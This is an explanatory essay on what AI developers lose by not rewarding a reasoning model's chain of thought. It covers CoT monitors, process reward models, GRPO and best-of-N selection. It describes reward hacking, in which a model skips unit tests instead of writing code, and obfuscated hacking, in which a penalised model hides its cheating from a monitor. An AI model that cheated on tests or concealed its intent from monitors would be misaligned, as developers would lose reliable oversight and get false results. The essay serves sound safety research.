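# What AI Developers Give Up by Not Rewarding a Model's Chain of Thought

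## What it means to leave a model's reasoning ungraded

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers a question or takes an action. Before editing a file to repair a program, for example, a model may write pages of notes, mostly in ordinary English, about what the code does and what to try. People and other models can read these notes, so the chain of thought has become one of the main places where AI developers look for signs of cheating or deception. To keep it useful for this purpose, some developers let no part of the training score depend on what the chain of thought says. They thereby give up feedback on reasoning that might make a model better at its work. How much they lose depends on exactly what the restriction forbids and on what counts as "better".

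### How a reward shapes reasoning

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The score can come indirectly from people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank a model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward. If a task's result can be checked, a short program can score it by comparing the answer with a key or by running tests. A reward that depends only on the result is called an outcome reward.

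Rewarding only the outcome still changes the chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes reinforcement learning as a search for chains of thought that make a high-reward answer more likely, so training keeps whatever reasoning turns out to be useful, without pushing the text to look good. Before reasoning models, people got a chain of thought by prompting an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, and that text was under the same pressure to seem helpful and harmless as the rest of the chatbot's output. A reasoning model's chain of thought is largely free of that pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It compares the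 chain of thought to the activations inside a neural network. Training shapes both only through their contribution to the final answer, so both may contain things that training discourages in the answer itself, such as an intention to misbehave.

A CoT monitor takes advantage of this. It is a second model that reads the first model's chain of thought, and often its actions, and flags misbehaviour. The standard example, also used in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), is a model that games the tests when it writes code.

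### One coding task, scored three ways

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the task. A model had to make a code repository pass its unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. A component called BuildTool did not exist yet. Instead of writing it, the model reasoned that a certain setup function would skip every test, and added that function to the test configuration.

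Suppose training produces three attempts at such a task. The first writes the missing component. The second makes an edit that skips the tests and says so in its reasoning. The third makes the same edit, but its reasoning contains only bland remarks about checking the configuration. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Attempt | Tests alone | Average rating of the reasoning steps | Tests, with a penalty for suspicious reasoning |
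|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the component | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Skips the tests and says so | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Skips the tests, bland reasoning | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

Scoring by tests alone gives all three attempts the same reward. Training will drift towards whichever is easiest to produce, which may well be a cheat, but the scoring rule doesn't favour a cheat with bland reasoning over one with candid reasoning.

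The middle column shows a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. The scorer is usually a process reward model (PRM), which developers train or prompt to rate each step. The candid cheat gets good marks for finding the failing tests and locating the missing component, then bad marks for deciding to skip. People expect process rewards to help because these marks give much more information than a single pass or fail. The bland cheat still scores fairly well, because none of its written steps looks wrong.

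Baker and colleagues trained a model under a rule like the one in the last column, which gave reward only if the tests passed and a CoT monitor raised no flag. A model that cheats openly can regain the reward either by writing the component or by continuing to cheat and leaving out the incriminating sentence. Which one the model learns depends partly on which is easier to learn. In that experiment, the model still cheated at a significant rate but its reasoning showed almost no sign of it, which is called obfuscated reward hacking.

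### What the refusal forbids

Write *c* for the chain of thought, *a* for the model's visible actions and *y* for the work it submits. A reward *r* leaves the reasoning ungraded if

r(c, a, y) = r(c′, a, y) for every pair of chains of thought c and c′.

Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded means that the reward must stay the same if only the reasoning changes. A reward that would change is trace-based, and developers who leave reasoning ungraded can't use it.

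The monitor's penalty fails the test, as do a PRM that rates steps inside the chain of thought and a reward for reasoning in a particular style or without offensive content. A penalty on long reasoning is a less obvious case because it measures only length, but it also fails, and Korbak and colleagues list it with the others. Baker and colleagues worry that a length penalty could lead models to move more of their reasoning into activations, where no monitor can read it.

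Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded means using no reward based on its chain of thought, whatever the reward's purpose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method is meant to make monitoring easier and uses no monitor during training, but its reward is still based on the chain of thought. One could fairly call it a flaw that a blanket refusal excludes rewards that might help monitoring along with those that prevent it.

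OpenAI's advice in 2025 was looser, recommending against strong optimization pressure on chains of thought and urging extreme caution with light pressure. Following even a simple rule takes careful engineering. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function.

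### What it leaves open

Much feedback passes the swap test. A developer can reward individual steps as long as they are visible actions, such as commands, file edits and calls to outside tools. In the BuildTool case, a rule that deducts points for editing the test configuration would catch both cheats without using the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues concede that the simple hacks in their experiment got through only because the monitor was given the reasoning but not the actions.

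Developers who leave a model's reasoning ungraded can also grade its submitted work in as much detail as they like. If a model submits a written proof, a process reward model (PRM) can rate it line by line. "Process reward" and "trace-based reward" therefore overlap but are not the same. When a model's worked solution is its answer, grading the steps means grading the submission. A reasoning model writes private notes before its solution, and a process reward grades the reasoning only if it scores those notes. A result about "process supervision" is therefore little evidence of what developers give up by leaving reasoning ungraded unless we know which text the reward scored.

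A developer can also sample several attempts at answer time, score each one, including its reasoning, with a PRM or a monitor, and release the highest-scoring attempt. Baker and colleagues tried a version of this, drawing up to 32 samples until the monitor accepted one. This doesn't change the model, so the model cannot learn to tailor its reasoning to the grader. However, the method uses more computing per answer, and any cheat the monitor misses still gets through. Training on the selected samples would also reintroduce the grading of reasoning.

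Finally, developers may read chains of thought to find and fix broken training tasks. During one of OpenAI's training runs, a model found a bug that let it exit a task before all the tests had run, and later a way to skip tests by raising an exception. Each trick spread to nearly every training environment. The monitor flagged both, the second before the human team noticed it. Staff patched the bugs, and the rate of hacking then fell sharply. The reward did not depend on the reasoning at any point. Baker and colleagues still count this as very slight pressure on the chain of thought, because the team fixes bugs that the model reveals in its reasoning and leaves those it exploits only without mentioning them, though they had found no evidence of this effect.

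Developers who leave a model's reasoning ungraded may still fine-tune it on written examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning starts, since this involves no reward. These examples could teach the model habits that make its reasoning harder to monitor, and later training could reinforce those habits.

### The forgone gain

The refusal costs whatever performance these permitted methods cannot supply. Call this the forgone gain: the best true performance a developer can reach with trace-based rewards, minus the best it can reach without them, at equal compute. For a compute budget B,

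G(B) = P_any(B) − P_blind(B),

where P_any is the best true performance over all reward designs and P_blind is the best over designs that pass the swap test.

Defined this way, G is never negative, because a developer who may grade reasoning is also free not to. An experiment can still show a loss from grading, because it compares one trace-based recipe with one alternative, and the recipe may be a bad one. The choice of alternative matters as much. P_blind includes rewards on visible actions and detailed grading of submitted work, so comparing a PRM only with a bare outcome reward will tend to overstate what a developer gives up by not grading reasoning. "Equal compute" also has to include the scorer, since a PRM that rates thirty steps in every attempt uses compute that could have gone to more attempts.

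Performance should be measured both by final accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right when training ends, and by speed of learning, how much training it needs to reach a given accuracy. For example, a run with outcome rewards might pass 70% of its tasks after 1,000 updates, while a run with step-level rewards reaches 70% after 500, and both level off at 75%. The step-level rewards would then double the speed of learning without raising final accuracy. A developer with plenty of compute would lose little by forgoing them, but one who had to stop at 500 updates would end up with a less accurate model. The accuracy lost by forgoing step-level rewards can therefore shrink as available compute grows.

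The remaining measure is the rate of solutions reached without cheating. If 20 of those 75 percentage points came from skipped tests, this rate would be 55%. Baker and colleagues measured it by undoing a model's changes to the tests and running the originals. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the altered tests but failed the originals. The penalised model in their experiment did better on this measure than the unpenalised one, so the case for refusing such penalties cannot rest on capability.

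### Two meanings of "monitorability tax"

Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable, which means accepting either a slightly weaker model or one that needs more computing to produce answers. The phrase adapts "alignment tax", which refers to what developers give up to make an AI system behave as they intend. A blog essay, *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, traces that idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. Baker and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues, who used "alignment tax" to describe how their model, after training on human feedback, did worse than the original GPT-3 on some public benchmarks, including question answering and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in removed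 much of the loss.

The second form has less to do with rewards. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares models of different sizes from the same family at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computing per answer. The post uses "monitorability tax" for both this extra computing and the small loss of capability a developer accepts by switching to the smaller model.

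In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2022 paper, shows how to express a model's lost performance as the extra inference it needs to recover that performance. If the weaker model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to a rival.

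The forgone gain is the part of the first form that comes from restricting training rewards. A developer could grade reasoning freely and still pay to run a smaller model that thinks for longer, or leave reasoning ungraded and deploy the largest model available. An estimate of the loss from restricting rewards is therefore little help in estimating the loss from choosing a smaller model, and vice versa.

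### Why the asset is fragile

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be worth reading. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down because the standard network design limits how many consecutive steps it can work through internally. On easier tasks, it tends to write its reasoning down anyway, though training could remove this tendency.

Researchers see four ways a model's chain of thought could become harder to monitor. First, much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the text drift away from legible English, because outcome rewards don't depend on legibility. Second, supervising the chain of thought directly, which developers avoid by leaving it ungraded, could make the text a less faithful guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Third, training the answer to please a grader may also change the reasoning, because the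 same weights produce both. Fourth, new architectures might let a model reason at length in internal numerical states without writing anything.

Leaving reasoning ungraded deals with only one of those four, and the others remain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are already weakening. Korbak and colleagues wrote that a developer might reasonably use process supervision if it made a model dramatically better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, so they never asked for an unconditional ban.

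## What step-level rewards can add in theory

A reward on individual steps could help training by supplying information that the final result doesn't contain, or by helping the training algorithm make better use of the result. A developer who doesn't grade reasoning can often find another way to use results better, but can't make up for the missing information.

### What GRPO does with a single score

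Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes G attempts at the same problem, and attempt i earns a reward rᵢ. GRPO then gives each attempt an "advantage", which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

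Training makes an attempt's tokens (words and word fragments) more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts reach the right answer and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a good idea, a pointless detour and a slip that the model later repairs, GRPO reinforces all three equally. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that choosing the right lemma in a proof may matter more than writing the tokens that only make a sentence grammatical. The effect of reinforcing useless tokens should average out, since they appear in failures as well as successes, but this takes many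 samples.

GRPO also learns only from differences within a group. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all succeed is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G, so

P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With G = 8 and p = 0.02, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.98⁸, so about 85% of groups give no signal. With p = 0.3, the figure is about 6%. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) derives the same formula and reports that a 7-billion-parameter model had no successful attempts on about 42% of the prompts in a standard maths training set. The paper adds that the model may still change on such prompts, because GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which applies even when the rewards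 give no signal.

Larger groups help, but at p = 0.02 a group of 64 still gives no signal about 27% of the time, and it takes eight times as much compute to sample as a group of 8. If p is practically zero, no feasible group is large enough. A scorer that can detect that one failed attempt got halfway would then add information that no processing of the outcomes could recover, because the outcomes are all zero.

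### Step rewards that leave the goal alone

Researchers were rewarding intermediate steps long before language models, a practice called "reward shaping", and it often went wrong. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. A maths model could do much the same if it earned 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for every step that looked sound. A correct four-step solution would earn 1.4, but a wrong solution padded out to twenty harmless steps would earn 2.0.

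Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a reasoning model the state is the problem plus everything written so far, and the potential might be a guess at how promising that text is. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

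where γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, a common choice for language models, the extra rewards over an attempt of T steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Everything in the middle cancels, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the potential of every finished attempt is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the problem. All attempts at that problem shift by the same amount, so the best way of solving it stays the best. Riding in a loop now earns nothing, and neither does a padding step that leaves the potential where it was. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the task. (A "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, and here it means the model's way of writing.)

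Shaping doesn't change the total reward, but it does change how much reward remains partway through an attempt. From state s_t onwards, the remaining rewards add up to R − Φ(s_t), where R is the outcome reward. After a promising start, the later steps therefore get little credit if the attempt succeeds and a lot of blame if it fails. This makes the learning signal less noisy without changing its average direction, so the model needs fewer samples. In a related result, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as better starting values for several older algorithms that learn a value for each action.

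With GRPO, potential-based rewards can help only if each one stays attached to its step. If a developer adds them up and gives GRPO one total per attempt, they contribute only the constant −Φ(s₀), which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

If step rewards only provided shaping, developers who went without them would mostly lose training speed, and that loss would shrink as compute grew. But the guarantee is only that shaping leaves the best possible policy unchanged. Real training stops well short of that policy, so two runs that share a best policy can still end with different policies.

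### Progress as the reward for a step

Early process reward models scored whether a step was correct or relevant. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. They reward progress instead. Let V^μ(s) be the chance that some model μ, continuing from the text s, reaches the right answer. The reward for a step is

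A^μ = V^μ(text after the step) − V^μ(text before the step).

They call μ the prover. This reward is a difference in potential, where Φ is the prover's chance of success. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that for any prover, a policy that maximises total progress also maximises the original reward. Rewarding the chance of success itself has no such guarantee. They constructed a task in which doing so leads to a policy that falls short of the best by at least 1/3, on a total reward scale of 0 to 1.

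Rewarding each step by the current chance of success can encourage a model to add useless steps. Suppose a strong prover has a 90% chance of solving a problem, and restating the question leaves that chance unchanged. Five restatements would receive a total reward of 4.5, but they would receive nothing if the reward were the change in that chance. When Setlur and colleagues trained models using a strong prover's chances of success as the reward, the models learned only to rephrase the question.

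Setlur and colleagues show that if the prover is the model in training, adding its progress rewards produces exactly the same policy update as using the outcome reward alone, so any extra benefit must come from a different prover. A very weak prover fails whichever step it continues from, and a very strong one succeeds, so neither is useful for distinguishing good steps from bad ones. For example, if a step raises the model's own chance of success from 5% to 10%, a prover that gets four tries and keeps the best goes from 19% to 34%, which makes the step stand out more. A prover with a hundred tries goes from 99.4% to almost 100%, which makes the step hard to notice.

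They tested this on a toy task where a model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens and was rewarded only for the whole sequence. Training with progress rewards reached 100% success within 350 updates, while the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Only provers of moderate strength helped. On maths problems, with models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and needed about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so the larger model wasn't simply copying a better teacher.

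Pure shaping should speed up learning without changing the optimum. Neither run reached the optimum, so part of the accuracy gain may simply reflect faster learning. The gain may also come from how Setlur and colleagues' method credits steps. It credits each step with its immediate progress and ignores the progress that follows, so the cancellation in the telescoping sum doesn't apply, and the prover's assessment of a step can change the direction of training. That helps when the prover's and the model's assessments of which steps are useful broadly match, and their theorem predicts less improvement as those assessments diverge.

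### Estimating a step's value by finishing the solution

Developers can estimate the chance of success after a given step by having a model finish the solution from there many times and counting how often the answer is right. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, labels steps this way without human graders and trains a PRM to predict the labels. The labels can be percentages rather than simply right or wrong, as in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), which takes a similar approach.

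Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, do without the PRM and use the counts directly during training. From the text s_t they sample K completions and average their final rewards:

V̂(s_t) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K.

The credit for a step is the estimated chance of success after it minus the estimated chance before it. If three of nine completions succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, every token in the step gets a credit of 5/9. The model doesn't train on the extra completions used to make these estimates. The method works because a language model can restart from any piece of text, whereas most reinforcement learning environments can only restart from the beginning.

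Most steps hardly changed the chance of success, so giving every step equal credit, as GRPO does, seems crude. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, is designed to assign credit more precisely by training a second network to predict the value of each state. But when Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether this network could pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than guessing for most of training.

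VinePPO replaces the network's predictions with completions and keeps the rest of PPO, including the reward for a correct final answer. It beat PPO and GRPO on two maths datasets. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the total time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. This is good evidence that rewarding only final answers can provide some of the benefit people expect from process rewards.

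*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) points out that the computation required grows with the length of the reasoning. Thirty steps with nine completions each means 270 extra completions for a single attempt, and a current reasoning model may write hundreds of steps. Completions are also little help on the hardest problems. If the chance of success from some point is 2%, all nine completions will fail about 83% of the time.

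### Whether such credit counts as grading the reasoning

VinePPO's reward depends only on the final answer, so changing only the chain of thought doesn't change the reward. It can change the credit for an individual step, because different wording may lead the completions to different answers. A ban on any score that depends on the reasoning would therefore cover VinePPO, if read literally.

It is more sensible to allow such credit. The credits for a whole attempt add up to R − V̂(s₀), the outcome reward minus a number that depends only on the problem, so the method only redistributes a fixed total among the steps. By Setlur and colleagues' result, the average update is also the same as the outcome reward would produce. In the BuildTool case, a sentence proposing to skip the tests would gain credit if it made passing more likely. Training might then strengthen the cheat sooner, but the model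 would gain nothing by hiding it. A developer who leaves reasoning ungraded can therefore use this kind of credit, and a fair estimate of the forgone gain should include it in the baseline.

The answer changes when a trained model predicts the value of a step. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer only on whether final answers were right, then labels each step by how much it changes the scorer's confidence. No human judges the steps, but the scorer takes the text as input, so a sentence that only sounds promising can raise the score. Such a scorer would be trace-based if used as a reward on a chain of thought, as would a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

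A separate prover that finishes the solution is a harder case. Nobody rates the wording, but a step earns credit only if a different model can use it. This puts pressure on the text that the outcome reward doesn't, so it breaks the rule, even though pressure to be understandable to another model might conceivably help a monitor. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents a mixed case. A judge compares several attempts and picks one segment that may have been decisive, and completions from the segment's two ends then determine its value. The judge chooses which segment gets credit but not how much, so a strict developer would have to show it only the visible actions.

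Even ordinary PPO uses a value network that takes the chain of thought as input. Its effect on training depends on λ, which controls how much credit relies on the network's predictions. At γ = λ = 1, as *TPPO* (2026) sets out, the credit at state s_t is R − V(s_t), the reward minus the network's prediction. The prediction is then only a baseline, which can't favour one next token over another on average. At lower values of λ, the network's errors can affect which reasoning gets reinforced.

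### The step rewards already inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO already assigns credit step by step, because attempts at the same problem often begin with the same tokens. For example, three of six attempts might share an opening and then diverge, earning 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. GRPO raises the probability of the shared opening once and lowers it twice. The net effect is the same as if a PRM had scored the opening at 0.33, the average of its three continuations, against a group mean of 0.42. This is a small version of VinePPO's estimate, made from attempts that GRPO had to sample anyway. Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO and the PRM version have the same training objective if the algorithm makes one update per batch and weights all tokens in the batch equally.

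The proof is sound, but it has limited practical use for a developer. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts had no overlap at all. However, one shared opening token counts as overlap, so that figure is compatible with very little step-level credit. Overlap grew as accuracy levelled off, so the implicit step rewards were most detailed when the model had least left to learn from the data. Once an attempt diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens share a single score, as before. If every attempt fails, the average reward is zero at every branch.

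The analysis did expose a flaw in GRPO. In the example, training makes the shared opening less likely even though it belongs to the best of the six attempts, and the effect is three times as strong because three attempts contain it. Sullivan and Koller correct this by dividing each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. Their version beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on maths benchmarks and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half the training steps, on average. The size of the gain is uncertain because the models had only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and the margins of error on the smaller benchmarks were wide. Developers who don't grade reasoning can still use the fix, since the reward depends only on outcomes. Comparisons between a PRM and standard GRPO may therefore attribute gains to the PRM that a better outcome-only algorithm would also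 produce.

### How far outcome data can replace step data

Jia and colleagues ask how much more one can learn from data with a true reward for each of H steps than from data that records only the total. Their method takes the totals and fits a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the step rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that needs them. With n recorded attempts, the error in the predicted performance of a policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

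H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n),

where M is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did so.

The result is surprising because errors on individual steps could cancel. A fitted function might overrate the third step by 0.5, underrate the seventh by 0.5, and still match the total. The proof relies on many attempts passing through the same state. Different beginnings then combine with different endings, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in the total of another.

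Data can cover single steps far more easily than whole attempts. Suppose an attempt has twenty steps with two choices at each, the data comes from random choices, and a policy always makes one particular choice. The policy's full sequence appears about once in a million attempts. But if the state records only the step number, each of its choices appears in half the data, and C is 2. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data is statistically no harder to learn from than step data, up to factors polynomial in H.

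A chain of thought doesn't fit this picture well. Its state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never arrive at the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, with tokens as actions, coverage of single steps essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts, which in the example raises C from 2 to about a million. The theorem therefore offers little practical reassurance about either kind of data. This doesn't prove that step data would do better, because the standard guarantees for step data also depend on C. How much data a language model needs depends on how well it generalises between similar texts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

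The result also requires that the true reward function be among the candidates and that the data come from a fixed policy, whereas GRPO keeps generating new attempts as the model changes. A polynomial factor can be large, too: an error that grows with H^(3/2) requires data that grows with H³, a factor of 27,000 for thirty steps. This is an upper bound and may be very loose, but the gap could still be large enough to matter to anyone paying for compute. Finally, a developer who leaves reasoning ungraded could not use the fitted function as a reward on the chain of thought, since it scores the text of each step.

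The comparison also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards, so a step matters only for what it adds to the total. People who label steps by hand may also care about other things, such as whether the reasoning is correct. A solution that reaches the right answer through a false argument gets a perfect outcome reward, and only someone who checks the steps can mark it down.

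## Gains from ranking finished solutions step by step

The simplest way to measure the value of checking steps is to leave the model unchanged and have a scorer choose among its finished solutions. Much of the early evidence for process rewards comes from such experiments. They show how well a process reward model (PRM) picks answers, but not what a model would learn by training on the PRM's scores.

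### How best-of-N selection works

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to the same problem and a scorer picks one. The scorer has no answer key, so it must judge from the text. Developers train an outcome reward model (ORM) on solutions marked only as right or wrong, and it gives each new solution a single probability of being right. A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a probability of being correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied the step probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct.

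Suppose a shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25% and then adds 10% tax. A model writes two solutions, and the PRM gives each step the score in brackets. The scores are illustrative.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The price falls 25%, then rises 10% (0.97) | 25% of 80 is 20 (0.97) |
| Step 2 | Together, that is a fall of 15% (0.30) | The reduced price is 60 (0.96) |
| Step 3 | 15% of 80 is 12 (0.98) | 10% of 60 is 6 (0.95) |
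| Step 4 | The final price is $68 (0.96) | The final price is $66 (0.97) |
| PRM score (product) | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| ORM score | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The ORM picks A, which is wrong, and the PRM picks B. Multiplying step scores puts long solutions at a disadvantage, since ten steps scored 0.97 each give a product of 0.74 and twenty give 0.54. This mattered little in practice, because accuracy changed by less than a point when Lightman and colleagues used the lowest step score instead.

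Researchers usually compare scorers with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Because majority voting ignores the reasoning, it is the best baseline for judging what reading the reasoning adds. An ORM is less suitable because it also reads the reasoning, so like AutoPSV's scorer, it would be trace-based if used as a reward on a chain of thought.

### The first comparison, on grade-school problems

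In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They measured final-answer error and reasoning error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. One solution to a problem about face masks contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer.

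The model generated 96 solutions per problem. To choose among them, the researchers added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. They picked the answer with the highest total, then the highest-scoring solution that gave that answer.

| Training of the model | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
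| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on outcomes alone gave nearly as many right answers as training on human-written solutions, but much worse reasoning. Ranking solutions with either the PRM or the ORM then helped a great deal. The PRM was barely better, and the difference in reasoning error was well within the noise. This was a weak test of step labels, because the PRM started from the ORM's weights and was trained on only 1,560 hand-labelled solutions.

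The ORM had apparently learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be peculiar to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

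### PRM800K and competition problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4 to write step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For labelling, the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, because these showed where it was mistaken. In smaller tests, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

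For each of 500 held-out problems, two reward models chose from up to 1,860 solutions. The process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, picked a right answer on 78.2% of problems. The outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained only on whether final answers are correct, did so on 72.4%, only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent American school exams and maths competitions, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

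The PRM and ORM had trained on different solutions, so the gap might have come from the data. To test this, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained small scorers on identical solutions and varied only the labels: the large PRM's judgment of each step, its single verdict on the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Scorers trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on the single verdicts also did better than those trained on answer checks, which give good marks to right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Part of the benefit of step labels therefore comes from avoiding that mistake, and the rest from showing where an error is. In this experiment a little step data did about as well as a lot of outcome data, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference.

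Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to select among finished solutions, all written by a fixed model that never trained on the PRM's scores. The 78.2% is the accuracy from having the PRM pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. It doesn't measure how much the model would improve through reinforcement learning with the PRM's scores as its reward.

### The "negative alignment tax"

Lightman and colleagues nevertheless argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Since it also performed better, they wrote, it has a negative alignment tax, meaning that developers who choose the safer method also get the more capable system. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, qualified this claim with "at least in the math domain".

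The experiments support only the performance half of this claim. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that the results were about capabilities and that the case for safety rested on an analogy. This seems right, and the experiments could not have tested the safety concern relevant here, because a model that never trains on its grades can't learn to write for the grader. Bowen Baker, one of the paper's co-authors, was later first author of the 2025 study in which a penalised model learned to cheat without saying so.

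The model had no separate private notes, so the PRM was also scoring the submitted solution. Even a large negative tax here would therefore not show that a developer loses anything by leaving private reasoning ungraded.

### Finding errors and picking answers

Best-of-N results don't show whether a PRM finds mistakes or merely recognises likely answers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built a direct test of error-finding. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, mostly to competition problems. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each, and at least three had to agree. A scorer must find that step or conclude that there is none. If it gets a share *a* of the flawed solutions right and a share *b* of the sound ones, its F1 score is

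F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A scorer that approves everything gets 0 out of 100, and one that correctly approves 90% of sound solutions but locates only 20% of errors gets 33.

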